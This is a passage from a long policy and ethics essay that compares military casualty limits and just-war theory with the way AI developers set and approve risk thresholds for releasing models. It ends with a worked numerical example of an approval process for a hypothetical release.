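| Can those it binds change the limit? | Local commanders cannot, but national leaders can | Yes, company leaders can, with the Board's approval at Anthropic |

Armed forces do better on the second point, though less than it seems. A general in Washington does not share a field commander's wish to destroy a particular target, but both want to win the war. Similarly, an AI company's board may be less attached to a launch date than the product team, but the company it governs will earn the revenue. Anthropic's trustees are a partial exception, though they have a vote on a Risk Report only when marginal risk is important to the report's argument.

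Personal responsibility also differs between the two cases. A commander who knowingly orders a clearly excessive attack can go to prison, while a chief executive who approves a model with a high but truthfully described risk may break no law. Anthropic does name the two posts whose holders make this decision, so an investigator would at least know whom to question.

AI developers are more open than militaries about changes to their limits. Israel's leadership raised its casualty limits within hours, through an order the public did not see. Anthropic publishes each new version of its policy by the day it takes effect, lists the changes, and needs its Board's approval for them. But the limits still change quickly, and Anthropic issued five versions between 24 February and 8 July 2026.

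In the July version, Anthropic narrowed the research threshold so that it would not count as crossed if AI was making research much faster than it would otherwise be but overall progress was steady or slowing. The change came one week before the mid-July models that the August Risk Report assessed. Anthropic explained that the threshold was meant to detect runaway acceleration, which steady progress would not show. Four months later, the company declared the narrower threshold met, so the change did not let it avoid the question for long. Outsiders would still have more confidence in a limit that the company could not redefine shortly before measuring itself against it.

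### Employees who disagree

When a company approves its own releases, its staff are often the only people who know enough to object. Anthropic shares the full Risk Report with at least 200 employees. Staff can report violations of the policy anonymously, and the company promises to protect them from retaliation. If a complaint concerns the Responsible Scaling Officer, staff must be able to send it to at least one Board member.

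The reporting process covers only violations of the policy, so it does not help an employee who thinks a release is too dangerous even though the company followed its own rules. That employee can criticise the draft Risk Report. After the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve the report, they pass such criticism to the Board and the Trust.

Anthropic also promises not to use non-disparagement agreements in ways that would discourage current or former employees from raising safety concerns in public.

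Companies have good reasons to guard information about unreleased models, but outside evaluators cannot do their work if employees are unsure what they may share. A written list of what employees may tell evaluators would protect honest employees from later being accused of a leak, and would make a real breach easier to prove.

### Limits on capability

In November 2026 OpenAI proposed that developers agree on common, evolving limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argued in a post that an AI far beyond human understanding might also be beyond human control, even if its makers had aligned it perfectly (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*). Developers would need safeguards in place before each step up (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

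Bloomberg's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Urges Industry Limits on AI Development* (2026) explains that the limits proposed by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, could rest partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text. A model that always gives the correct next word a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10, and one that always gives it one in five has a perplexity of 5. Lower perplexity means better prediction, so a limit on capability would be a minimum perplexity.

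Perplexity takes little compute to calculate, and developers could compare results if they all used the same secret text. But it measures only how well a model predicts text. A company at the limit could, for instance, keep training its model to be better at hacking without improving its predictions.

That is a weakness of perplexity, not of shared limits in general. A shared limit would remove the excuse that a competitor will go ahead anyway, if everyone could check compliance. But a capability limit does not set an acceptable level of risk, because two equally capable models can carry very different risks if one is available to everyone and the other only to vetted hospitals. And if the companies set the limit and decide when to loosen it, the people exposed to the risk gain no say in either decision.

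In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says he wants legislation. He proposes risk assessments, testing and auditing, and outside evaluators who work inside each company with employee-like access. He also proposes slowing frontier AI development generally and setting a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems keep building better AI systems with little human help.

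Anthropic has taken some steps voluntarily. Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model* (2026), quoting TechCrunch, reports that the company delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) describes a pause in the general release of new advanced models. Both reports could be true, since training and release are separate decisions. Anthropic can end either pause on its own.

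### An approval level outside the company

Before the current laws took effect, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, noted that it was unclear which thresholds would be appropriate and how to set them. Between August and October 2024, they asked 166 experts how much they agreed with 98 statements about thresholds, and ran a public consultation alongside the survey.

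A survey like this can show where informed people agree, which would help a regulator draft rules, but it doesn't give experts the authority to accept a risk of death for everyone else. Experts can help estimate a risk. Deciding how much of it to impose on other people also requires someone who is accountable to those people.

Anthropic accepts part of this argument. It writes in its policy that the best arrangement would probably have third parties decide which developers must argue for the safety of their systems, and which arguments are adequate. In June 2026 it proposed a federal law based on this idea in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. Large developers would publish regular risk reports and hire at least one independent evaluator. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, these developers would also report serious security incidents within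 15 days, and the government could block risky models.

Tech Policy Press' *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* argues more broadly that voluntary self-governance leaves critical gaps in protection against systems that could kill people. A power to block releases would fill the largest gap, because a company that honestly reports an alarming risk can still decide for itself to accept it.

Reviews could delay releases. METR needed eleven weeks to assess one subject at one company. At that speed, a single team could complete four reviews a year, while a developer that released a model every two months would need six. The wait would sometimes do harm, for example if a hospital needed the new model to find flaws in its network before criminals did. Evaluators who already work inside the company could shorten the wait by starting before the model is finished. The regulator could also accept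 one analysis for a group of similar models, as Anthropic suggests, and spend its time on models that add new dangers.

A deadline would help too, but the law would have to specify whether a model is approved or refused if the regulator misses it. With automatic approval, a company can benefit from sending thousands of pages to a small office, while automatic refusal means officials can block a model without giving a reason. For models that could cause very large losses, the safer choice is automatic refusal with a right to a quick decision from a court or a more senior official.

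A regulator can judge a developer's safety argument without being able to build a model. It can notice that the argument depends on an untested assumption and require the developer to fix this, just as the FAA can refuse a launch without designing a better rocket. But developers know their own models best, and Anthropic acknowledges that no well-established organisations or procedures exist for outside review of this kind. The main danger is a regulator that can't tell a good argument from a well-written one. It would approve almost everything, and the company could cite the approval as proof of safety.

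A fixed legal definition may also miss the next kind of model and burden small companies, according to a Lawfare commentary. Those are reasons to let a regulator update its tests and to exempt developers far from the frontier. They are weaker reasons to oppose having someone outside the largest companies decide.

Developers could capture the approval process. An evaluator that depends on them for income has a reason to be lenient, and a company can look for the most lenient one. Anthropic's proposal addresses this by banning financial ties and setting up a system to rate and assign evaluators. Anthropic also has an interest in the rules it proposes, since a large developer can afford compliance more easily than a new competitor. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of trying to lock in its dominance.

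Governments can also have an interest in approving a release. They buy AI for their armed forces and want to stay ahead of other countries, so an official might approve a dangerous model for much the same reasons as the company. Moving the decision outside the company would not be enough if the official could approve in secret. Publishing each decision, with the estimated risk and the reason for accepting it, would let legislators and courts see whether the regulator ever refuses a release. It would also at least let people in other countries, who bear some of the risk but have no vote, see the decisions and object to them.

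## Whether the moral case for harming bystanders in war carries over

A regulator that could block AI releases would still need a reason to allow some of them. The expected harm from a widely used model may include deaths, mostly among people who never agreed to the risk. Philosophers of war have long debated why a commander may go ahead with an attack that is expected to kill bystanders. Their arguments depend on features of war that an AI release may lack, such as an enemy who is already attacking.

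### Harm as a side effect

The oldest argument is the doctrine of double effect, which goes back to Thomas Aquinas's account of killing in self-defence. It holds that a person may sometimes cause harm as a side effect when it would be wrong to cause the same harm deliberately. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* gives the example of two bombers who kill equal numbers of civilians. The doctrine forbids one bomber from killing them to weaken the enemy's resolve, but it can permit the other to bomb a military target while foreseeing that civilians will die.

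A common version sets four conditions:

- The act itself is good, or at least not wrong.
- The person intends the good effect and not the harm.
- The harm is not the means of producing the good effect.
- There is a serious enough reason to allow the harm.

An AI developer can usually meet all but the last of these conditions easily. Releasing software is not wrong in itself, and the company neither aims at attacks on hospitals nor relies on them to make the model useful. A company that releases a model partly to find out how people misuse it has more difficulty, because some of what it learns will come from harm to real victims.

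But a factory owner who saves money on filters and lets poison run into a river also meets those conditions. Whether the doctrine permits an act therefore depends almost entirely on whether the reason for it is serious enough, and the doctrine gives no method for deciding that.

Michael Walzer, whose *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977) shaped the modern debate, added that people who foresee that they will harm bystanders must also try to reduce the harm, even if this means accepting more risk themselves or giving up some of the benefit. On the traditional view, as McMahan describes it, soldiers must accept greater danger for this purpose up to a point, and theorists disagree about where it lies.

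In *Proportionality in the Morality of War*, the philosopher Thomas Hurka gives the lives of a country's own soldiers and those of foreign civilians roughly equal weight. A country may care more about its own soldiers, but they have accepted a risk of death that foreign civilians have not, and he judges that these two considerations roughly cancel out. He therefore doubts that NATO was right to keep its aircraft above 15,000 feet over Yugoslavia in 1999. If they had occasionally flown lower to identify targets, the civilians saved would probably have outnumbered the aircrew lost.

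An AI company can make a release safer by giving up revenue, computing power or its lead over competitors, without anyone there having to risk their life. If a pilot must sometimes fly within range of anti-aircraft guns to spare civilians, a developer has little excuse for refusing another month of safety work because it would be expensive.

### Which benefits count

Another argument is based on rights. An attacker may lose the right not to be killed, but a bystander has done nothing to lose it, so killing her wrongs her. Killing her may still be permissible overall as the lesser evil if it prevents something much worse. Seth Lazar, in his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy article on war, describes proportionality as weighing the evil an act inflicts against the evil it averts.

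Hurka argues that only the goods contained in a war's just aims count toward justifying its harms. He imagines a justified war that would also lift the world out of a recession. He argues that the recovery, though real, could not make an otherwise disproportionate war acceptable, because economic gains cannot justify killing. The table applies his examples to benefits that a developer might claim.

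| Benefit claimed for a release | Closest case in Hurka | Does it count? |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue and economic growth | A war that ends a recession | No |
| Faster research | A war that speeds up nuclear technology | No |
| Protecting hospitals from attacks already under way | Resisting aggression | Yes |
| Keeping a rival from a lawful commercial lead | Stopping a country from cutting its own oil exports | No |
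| Keeping a rival from later aggression | Disarming a country that might attack in future | Only if there is already a sufficient reason to fight |
| Profits to spend on safety research | Peace talks made possible by a wartime coalition | No |

Staying ahead of a rival is the benefit closest to military advantage, but how close depends heavily on who the rival is. The wartime argument does not apply if the rival is a company that would only sell more subscriptions. If a hostile government would use the technology to attack its neighbours, preventing that is the right kind of aim. But Hurka denies that the mere chance of future aggression justifies starting a war, and he gives Israel's 1981 raid on an Iraqi reactor as an example of a wrongful attack made on that basis.

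It is harder to say whether medical progress can justify harming bystanders. Disease is not aggression, and Hurka excludes scientific gains from the benefits that can justify harm in war. Outside war, however, many people would divert a runaway trolley from a track with five people on it to a track with one, so harming a bystander can seem justified even when the danger does not come from an attacker. But the person at the switch has seconds to act and no other way to save the five, whereas a developer's medical benefits may be years away, and the developer could often get them by giving the model only to vetted researchers.

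Hurka counts every kind of harm against a war but only some kinds of benefit in its favour, so economic damage counts but economic gain does not. In peacetime, this restriction on benefits would forbid much of ordinary life, including delivering furniture by lorry, since lorries sometimes kill people. Hurka proposes the restriction only for war, where soldiers set out to kill, and it would be unreasonable to apply it to every small risk.

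Still, a developer cannot combine the most convenient parts of both standards. The wartime argument can permit a great deal of harm, but only for a narrow set of purposes. If a company defends a large risk of death by comparing its competition to a war, it can't also count its revenue among the benefits that justify the risk.

### Whether the cause matters

A more basic problem with a military rule that ignores the aim of the war is that it can count a military gain as a benefit when it isn't one. Jeff McMahan (2004), in *The Ethics of Killing in War*, argues that destroying a bridge or winning a battle has value only if victory would do some good. A soldier fighting for Nazi Germany could not justify the deaths he caused by their contribution to a Nazi victory, because that victory would have been a further evil. If a war has no just aim, its soldiers generally have no good to weigh against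 the harm they do.

McMahan allows an exception when soldiers on the side with a just cause are about to massacre civilians and soldiers on the unjust side attack them to prevent it. The attack can be proportionate, because saving those civilians has value even though the attackers' side is fighting for an unjust cause. But if the unjust side could prevent the massacre by surrendering, it should surrender.

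Defenders of neutral rules have several replies. Yitzhak Benbaji argues that soldiers everywhere gain from an arrangement in which they give up their right not to be killed by one another and can follow orders without judging each war for themselves. Others appeal to the duty to obey a legitimate state. Henry Shue and Jeremy Waldron argue, as the ICTY committee did, that looser rules for the just side would soon become looser rules for both.

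In *Limiting the Killing in War*, Dill and Shue observe that Walzer and McMahan, despite their disagreement, both try to explain the rules of war in terms of which individuals have kept or lost their rights. If the rules are meant to limit killing once a war has started, they do not have to match anyone's rights exactly.

Lazar accepts much of this as an argument about law, but denies that it settles what a soldier should do. He also notes that an agreement among soldiers cannot explain why they may kill civilians, who were never party to it. This is a serious problem for extending the agreement to AI, where third parties have not agreed to anything either.

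The argument from consequences carries over better, because every developer can believe that it is the responsible one. A rule that let companies with good intentions impose more risk would soon let all companies do so. Developers should therefore face the same limits, however responsible they think they are.

But neutral rules are useful in war mainly because nobody can stop the war. A government can stop a release, so it does not have to accept the company's aim. If building a still more capable model is not worth the danger, progress toward that model does not count as a benefit of today's release.

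### Delay, shared blame and authority

In war, an attack is unnecessary if waiting until midnight would spare the people in the street without losing any military advantage. But delaying the release of an AI model usually means losing some of its benefits. Suppose a medical model would save 30 lives a month but lead to 60 deaths through misuse, and one more month of work would cut those deaths to 20. Waiting would mean not saving 30 people, but it would prevent 40 deaths from misuse, so the company should wait.

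If the same work took two months, 60 people would die because of the delay, and the work would still prevent only 40 deaths. A simple count would favour releasing the model at once. In a later chapter, *Proportionality and Necessity* (2014), Hurka gives more weight to harms that an act directly causes than to the benefits it produces. If each death caused by the release counted double, the 40 deaths would outweigh the 60 lives saved, and the company should wait. It could also avoid the dilemma by giving the model to hospitals first.

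The company might reply that the criminal, not the company, directly causes deaths from misuse. Armies make a similar argument about enemies who hide among civilians. Hurka considers a range of views on how far another person's wrongdoing reduces one's own responsibility, and finds no decisive argument for any of them. He rejects only the view that it always removes all responsibility, because any army with a just cause could then blame the enemy for every death.

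On one intermediate view he describes, the blame shifts when the victims chose to put themselves in danger, or when someone else's choice only affects how much harm an existing danger does, as when a government fails to repair its waterworks after a bombing. Neither condition is met when a criminal uses a model to attack a hospital, because the patients did not choose to be in danger and the criminal starts a new attack, so the developer's blame would not be reduced.

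The comparison with an enemy also fails because a developer supplies the model to the person who misuses it, whereas an army does not supply the fighters who hide behind civilians. When a model causes harm by acting against its instructions, there may be no other wrongdoer. Lazar also asks why civilians should have weaker protection because of something an enemy did to them. A patient in the hospital could object to the discount for the same reason.

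Just war theory also allows only a legitimate authority to take a country to war, and companies lack that authority. A government can at least claim to act for its own people, though enemy civilians never gave it authority to do so. Hurka thinks a government may give its own civilians' lives somewhat more weight than those of foreign civilians, much as a father may favour his daughter. A company has duties to its customers and shareholders, but they do not entitle it to put strangers' lives at risk.

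The 272 experts surveyed in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) assigned most of the responsibility for preventing AI harms to developers and governments, and judged the public the most vulnerable group. The paper notes that this split is also normal for aircraft and medicines. But people exposed to AI risks have little recourse, because the institutions that hold engineers and manufacturers to account barely exist for AI. A government's approval would give an AI release more authority than a chief executive's, though a government does not represent people in other countries.

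### Fair shares of risk

Most risks that people impose on one another have nothing to do with war. In *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, Sven Ove Hansson (2004) starts from the premise that everyone has a right not to be exposed to danger by others, and asks when other considerations override it. He considers a series of conditions and finds a problem with all but the last.

| When may you expose someone to a risk? | Problem |
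|---|---|
| When the total benefit is greater | One person's gain can pay for another's danger |
| When she herself gains more than she risks | Strangers could not drive through her town |
| When she gains from a system in which several people face the same risk | People could not trade different kinds of risk |
| When the exposure belongs to a social system of risk-taking that works to her advantage | A lower class could do all the dangerous work for a tiny gain |
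| When that system is also equitable | Hansson's preliminary proposal |

Hansson uses the example of a gas leak in a factory to show why comparing total expected deaths is not enough. The manager can send in the only available repairman, who has a 90 percent chance of dying, or vent the gas over 10,000 neighbours, each of whom has a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying. Sending the repairman means 0.9 expected deaths, and venting the gas means ten. Hansson argues that a rational person might still refuse to send him, because it would be unfair to expose one man to so much danger.

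Hansson's final condition could permit AI risks that the wartime argument would not. A farmer who never uses AI might get cheaper medicine because of it, while her chance of a dangerous power cut rises very slightly. If the arrangement as a whole leaves her better off and gives her a fair share of the gains, its justification doesn't require an enemy. Economic and scientific benefits count as long as they reach her.

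That last requirement is hard to meet. Drivers impose similar risks on one another, but the farmer cannot impose a comparable risk on an AI company. If most of the gains go to shareholders and users in rich countries, the arrangement looks more like the society with a lower class that does the dangerous work. A developer cannot fix this by making its model a little safer. Taxes, public services or cheap access to the model might help, but the company does not control most of these.

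Requiring everyone's consent would not work either. Each person could veto every activity that put them at any risk, and Hansson expects this would lead to a society of stalemates. Philosophers sometimes ask instead what people would agree to under fair conditions. Hansson replies that people follow different rules for handling uncertainty, and nobody has shown that they would reach agreement.

### The person who is eventually harmed

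T. M. Scanlon's contractualism comes closer to giving each person a veto, but only over principles they could reasonably reject. It holds that an act is wrong if any set of principles that nobody could reasonably reject would forbid it. Each person's objection counts separately, so a million slight inconveniences cannot together outweigh one death. This makes risk difficult to handle, because someone has to decide whether a person's objection is to the risk or to the harm that follows.

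*Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* (Endörfer 2025) uses the example of Jeb, an Amish farmer who never flies but loses an arm to debris from a passing aircraft. Ten million people like him live under flight paths, and each has a one-in-a-million lifetime risk of such an injury. Johann Frick and others hold the ex ante view, which considers each person's prospects beforehand. The small risk gives each person only a weak objection, so air travel may continue. On the rival ex post view, about ten people will almost certainly suffer injuries like Jeb's, and their objection has the full weight of a lost arm even though nobody yet knows who they are.

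The ex post view seems to forbid air travel, but compensation can change that. If $500,000 would fully make up for Jeb's injury, guaranteeing him that payment removes his strongest objection. On the ex ante view, a company could instead pay everyone under the flight paths 50 cents in advance, which has the same expected value, and owe Jeb nothing more. Endörfer calls this callous, which seems right.

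An AI developer should therefore compensate the people it actually harms, and a small benefit spread over everyone is no substitute. But identifying the victims may be impossible. Hansson imagines three chemicals that each give cancer to five people in every thousand exposed. The first causes a cancer that is otherwise almost unknown, so every victim can be found. The second raises leukaemia cases from 10 to 15, which is detectable in statistics, but no patient can tell whether the chemical caused their illness. The third raises lung cancer cases from 100 to 105, an increase that can't be distinguished from random variation.

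Most deaths from AI misuse would probably be hard to trace to a particular cause, as in the leukaemia and lung cancer cases. For example, the family of a patient who died during a ransomware attack could rarely show that the criminals would have failed without a particular model. A fund that developers contributed to could pay every victim of such attacks without requiring this proof. It could compensate for lost money and many injuries, but it could not fully compensate the dead, because no payment would leave them as well off as before.

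Human extinction raises a stranger problem for the ex ante view. Suppose two releases each give all 8 billion people a one-in-a-million chance of death. In the first, the deaths are independent, so about 8,000 people will die. The second carries a one-in-a-million chance that everyone dies together. Both releases have the same expected number of deaths and impose the same risk on each person, so the ex ante view treats them alike.

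On Endörfer's account of the ex post view, a harm has full weight only when it is almost certain that at least one person will suffer it. The 8,000 scattered deaths meet this condition but extinction does not, so the view may discount extinction heavily. It would then be stricter about the release that leaves humanity alive than about the one that risks extinction. Some philosophers want the view to respect a principle called "Equal Treatment for Equal Statistical Loss", discussed by Zameska, which would presumably rule out treating the two releases differently.

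Francis goes further and rejects the most popular versions of both views. He argues that it can be right to prevent a small risk of serious harm to many people rather than save a few from the same kind of harm when that harm is certain. A policy for catastrophic AI risk needs something like that conclusion, since neither compensation nor comparing individual prospects deals with the loss of everyone at once.

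In an emergency, wartime reasoning permits more than these peacetime theories do. Suppose attackers are shutting down a country's water supply, and a newly released model could stop them but would probably crash equipment at a few clinics. A government might defend the release as the lesser evil if nothing safer would work. Hansson's condition is harder to meet because a few patients bear most of the risk, unless the emergency measures as a whole protect everyone about equally. Neither kind of argument supports imposing a large risk of catastrophe for the sake of profit or faster research.

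### When others will go ahead anyway

A developer who accepts all this may still believe that it has to build dangerous systems. Anthropic and OpenAI both leave room for this reasoning in their policies. In outline:

1. Someone will soon release models this capable, whatever a careful developer does.
2. If the careful developer stops, less careful ones will take the lead.
3. The public is therefore safer if the careful developer continues.

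The argument compares a release with a world in which rivals go ahead, which can be a fair comparison. Hurka compares a war with doing nothing, but adds that failing to resist an aggressor may encourage the next one, and that this counts in favour of resisting. However, David Mellow argues that the comparison needs moral qualifications.

Suppose two robbers each plan to take the same woman's purse, and each can truthfully say that she will lose it anyway. If each may treat the other's crime as a fixed fact, neither harms her. But ignoring the other robber entirely would also be a mistake, since a passer-by could do her a favour by grabbing the purse first and giving it back. The moral case for the careful developer depends on whether it is more like a robber or the passer-by.

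For the same reason, adding up each developer's marginal risk can leave out most of the danger. Suppose five developers together create a 5 percent chance of catastrophe, and that if any one of them stopped, the others would fill most of the gap and the chance would fall only to 4.9 percent. Each developer's marginal risk is 0.1 percentage points, and the five add up to 0.5 points, a tenth of the total. This method holds no developer responsible for the other 4.5 points.

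The standard can also loosen over time. If each new model is allowed to be 1 percent riskier than the riskiest model already on the market, the permitted risk can double after about 70 releases, although no single increase looks important. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists as unsolved how to measure risk so that the measurements stay comparable and capture how risk accumulates across the industry.

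A developer that argues others will go ahead is also partly responsible for their doing so. A strong release shows rivals what is possible and gives their investors a reason to spend more. If each company speeds up because it expects the others to, each can be right about its rivals and still help cause the race. Any developer can think of itself as the careful one, so the argument also encourages careless developers to go ahead.

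Its best defence comes from a case in McMahan's article, in which a soldier in an unjust army secretly directs its attacks towards less important targets. McMahan regards him as effectively fighting for the other side, and thinks he may stay at his post if his replacement would serve the unjust cause better. McMahan leaves open how to judge a soldier who sabotages nothing but does as little as possible.

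A leading AI developer does far more than the minimum, so it needs evidence that its presence makes the industry safer. It could show that rivals had adopted its safeguards, that it had disclosed dangers they would have hidden, or that it had used its lead to slow down. Such evidence might justify taking part as the lesser evil. The evidence would be stronger if the company had made real sacrifices, as Walzer's duty requires.

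McMahan argues that an unjust army may fight to prevent a massacre only if it cannot prevent the massacre by surrendering and ending its own war. Similarly, a developer may use competition to justify the risks it imposes only while it cannot bring about a general halt or an enforceable limit. It should work for one of these and promise to stop if its competitors do. A company that opposed every such agreement could not plausibly claim that competition left it no choice.

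Even then, the argument covers only what the developer must do to keep its influence. The developer might need to train a powerful model to study its dangers, but this would not justify offering all of the model's abilities to the public.

### One release and the whole race

Approving each release on its merits can still produce a sequence that nobody should have started. Suppose model A would lead to 100 deaths through misuse. A year later, model B would help defenders prevent 80 of those deaths but lead to 50 new ones. Once A has been released, B saves a net 30 lives, so a regulator would be right to approve it. Yet the two models together lead to 70 more deaths than if neither had been released.

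Lazar explains that a war can be unnecessary even if each attack in it is necessary. An attack may be necessary to save soldiers who are already in danger, but they are in danger only because their country went to war. The lives that such attacks save therefore cannot help to justify the decision to fight. Similarly, preventing 80 deaths is a reason to release model B, but it does not help to justify having begun with A.

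The argument from competition can make this worse. A may have passed its own review because a rival was about to release something similar, so A added little risk. Every decision in the sequence would then be defensible, but the 70 deaths would not be counted in any of them.

The models' other benefits might be worth those deaths, but someone would have to argue for that openly, counting everything the industry has done and is likely to do next. A cumulative limit would cap the total without showing that it was worth accepting. Hansson's test suits this question better than the proportionality rule does because it applies to a whole system of risk-taking. A regulator using it would have to ask whether the farmer is better off with the race than without it and has a fair share of what it produces.

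## A worked approval for a hypothetical AI release

Suppose a company wants to offer the public a new model that is unusually good at finding flaws in software. The model will run on the company's own computers, so the company can change or withdraw it later. Before the release, staff estimate how many outsiders the model may kill, compare that estimate with preset limits, and find out who has authority to approve the release.

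All the numbers for this company, its model and its limits are invented. Real developers publish few numbers that could replace them, because most of their thresholds describe capabilities. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) gives "meaningful uplift" towards a biological weapon as an example of a phrase too vague to enforce consistently.

### The estimate

The staff consider two pathways to harm and count only the deaths that the release would add.

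Pathway A is attacks on hospital computers. Using the risk chain described earlier, the staff expect 400 extra attempts a year, a 2 percent success rate and 0.1 deaths per success:

**400 × 0.02 × 0.1 = 0.8 expected deaths a year**

Pathway B is a mass-casualty event, such as a biological attack, that would kill 10,000 people. The release adds 1 in 100,000 to the yearly chance of such an event on the central estimate, and 1 in 1,000 on a pessimistic estimate.

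| Expected deaths a year | Central estimate | Pessimistic estimate |
|---|---:|---:|
| Pathway A | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Pathway B | 0.1 | 10 |
| Total | 0.9 | 10.8 |

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) uses the same kind of sum for cyberattacks, measured in dollars. For biological weapons, Anterola, Ball and colleagues found the public evidence too thin to support a numerical limit. A real company would face the same problem. It could find some evidence for pathway A, but both its figures for pathway B would be closer to guesses.

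### Three approval levels

| Expected deaths a year | Who may approve the release |
|---|---|
| Under 1 | The release manager |
| 1 to 10 | The company's board |
| Above 10 | An outside authority |

On the central estimate of 0.9, the release manager can approve the model alone. On the pessimistic estimate of 10.8, the decision goes straight to the outside authority, bypassing the board. The two estimates differ only in the guess about pathway B. The board would decide once the added yearly chance of a mass-casualty event reached 1 in 50,000, and the outside authority would decide once it passed about 1 in 1,100.

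Like a military cut-off value, these limits determine only who makes the judgement. A manager with an estimate of 0.9 still has to decide whether the benefits justify the risk.

The board would also have to decide if 2.25 percent of the attempts in pathway A succeeded instead of 2 percent, because the total would then be 1.0. Tests cannot measure success rates that finely. Anterola and colleagues cite a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed in two of ten attempts. With so few attempts, the true rate could be anywhere from about 3 to 56 percent.

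Rounding can also change who approves the release. When the FAA set its combined limit for rocket launches, it used a single significant digit to reflect the uncertainty in casualty estimates. Rounded the same way, 10.8 becomes 10, which does not exceed the limit of 10, so the board could approve the release even on the pessimistic estimate. The company should fix its rounding rule in advance so that staff can't choose the rule that gives them the approver they prefer.

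The Range Commanders Council's one-third rule, described earlier, would partly fix this. The central estimate of 0.9 is far above a third of the release manager's limit of 1, so a manager following the rule would have to calculate the uncertainty rather than rely on that estimate alone.

### Which estimate to use

Suppose the two figures for pathway B come from a panel of ten experts. Nine put the added yearly chance at 1 in 100,000, and one puts it at 1 in 1,000. The company could summarise their answers in three ways:

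| Summary of the ten answers | Added yearly chance of pathway B | Total expected deaths a year | Who may approve |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Median (the middle answer) | 1 in 100,000 | 0.9 | Release manager |
| Average | About 1 in 9,200 | 1.89 | Board |
| Highest answer | 1 in 1,000 | 10.8 | Outside authority |

The decision can therefore go to any of the three levels, depending on how the company combines the same ten answers. The median would stay the same even if the dissenting expert had said 1 in 10. If the company trusts all ten experts equally, only the average gives the expected harm, because it gives each expert's probability equal weight. A company that used the median to calculate "expected deaths" would understate them by half.

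However, one careless expert can dominate the average. If the dissenter had said 1 in 10, the average would imply about 100 deaths a year from pathway B alone. The company should therefore ask for the reasons behind an extreme answer before accepting or discarding it. One reason Murray and colleagues give for publishing detailed numbers is that experts can then find exactly where they disagree.

The company could avoid choosing a single summary of the harm too early by using the simulation method from *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), which Murray and colleagues applied to cyberattacks. The approver could then see both the average harm and the 95th percentile, which the harm has only a 5 percent chance of exceeding.

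A high percentile of the estimated harm is a sensible basis for choosing the approver, even if that person then weighs the average harm against the benefits. Sending a harmless model to a stricter reviewer delays its release, while letting a manager approve a dangerous one could lead to thousands of deaths. The drawback is that many more releases would need approval from outside the company. In the ransomware study by Murray and colleagues, the human experts' estimates had longer upper tails for more capable AI, so this rule would send the most capable models outside most often. That seems right, because nobody has experience with those models.

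### Adding a safeguard

The company could add a filter that halves the harm from pathway A. The total would fall to 0.5 expected deaths a year on the central estimate and 10.4 on the pessimistic one, but the approver would stay the same in both cases. The company should still add the filter because it would prevent 0.4 expected deaths a year. Armed forces must likewise take feasible precautions even when the expected harm is already within a commander's authority to approve.

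The estimate also affects which safeguard looks best. On the central estimate, halving pathway B would prevent only 0.05 expected deaths a year, an eighth of what the filter prevents. On the pessimistic estimate, it would prevent 5 and reduce the total to 5.8, which the board could approve. A company that looked only at the central estimate would spend its money on protecting hospitals and neglect the larger danger.

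Limiting who can use the model would reduce the harm from both pathways. Anterola and colleagues multiply expected harm by a factor that depends on how the developer releases the model. The factor is 1 for public access through the developer's servers, lower for vetted customers, and possibly higher than 1 for a model that anyone can download. If vetting cut the expected harm from both pathways to a tenth, the totals would be 0.09 and 1.08. The reduction for pathway B might be smaller, though, because one determined attacker who passed the vetting could be enough to cause the harm.

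The company would also have to show that its vetting works this well. In their cyber example, Anterola and colleagues calculate that vetted access would have to cut exposure to about 1.5 percent of the public-access level to keep expected added harm below $1 billion a year. They treat this figure as a target for auditors to check and do not assume that any existing system meets it. Auditors would need to know how often the vetting accepts false identities and how often attackers evade the monitoring or take over a customer's account.

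Another flaw of a single total is that a reduction in one pathway can offset an increase in the other. Once the filter has cut pathway A to 0.4, the chance of a mass-casualty event could rise fivefold, to 1 in 20,000 a year, before the total returned to 0.9. Separate limits for the two pathways would prevent this. *CENTRY* (2026) proposes a similar "risk budget" that limits how much risk each component of an AI system may contribute.

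### Five similar releases

Suppose the company makes five similar releases in a year, all without the filter. Each has an estimate of 0.9 expected deaths, so the release manager approves each one. Together they reach 4.5 expected deaths a year, which only the board may accept, but the board has not considered any of them.

A cumulative limit would close this gap. The second release would bring the total to 1.8, so the decision would go to the board, and a twelfth would bring it to 10.8, so the decision would go outside the company. The total should include every model still in use, because a model's harm continues for as long as people use it. The company's leaders should not be able to remove the limit on their own, as Israel's military leadership did with its daily limit in Gaza after two days.

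The harms from similar releases may not add up in this way. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) argues that a model adds minimal risk if it only copies capabilities that are already cheap and accessible elsewhere. Criminals who used the first model might switch to the second without making more attempts. If the five models together led to 500 extra attempts a year instead of 2,000, pathway A would add 1.0 expected deaths instead of 4.0, but the total would still exceed the manager's limit.

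The company can account for overlap by comparing a world with all its models to a world with none. If it instead compares each new model with those already available, every release after the first may look nearly harmless. Developers have not settled on one baseline. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, some compare a new model with human performance, some with their own previous model, and others with competitors' models.

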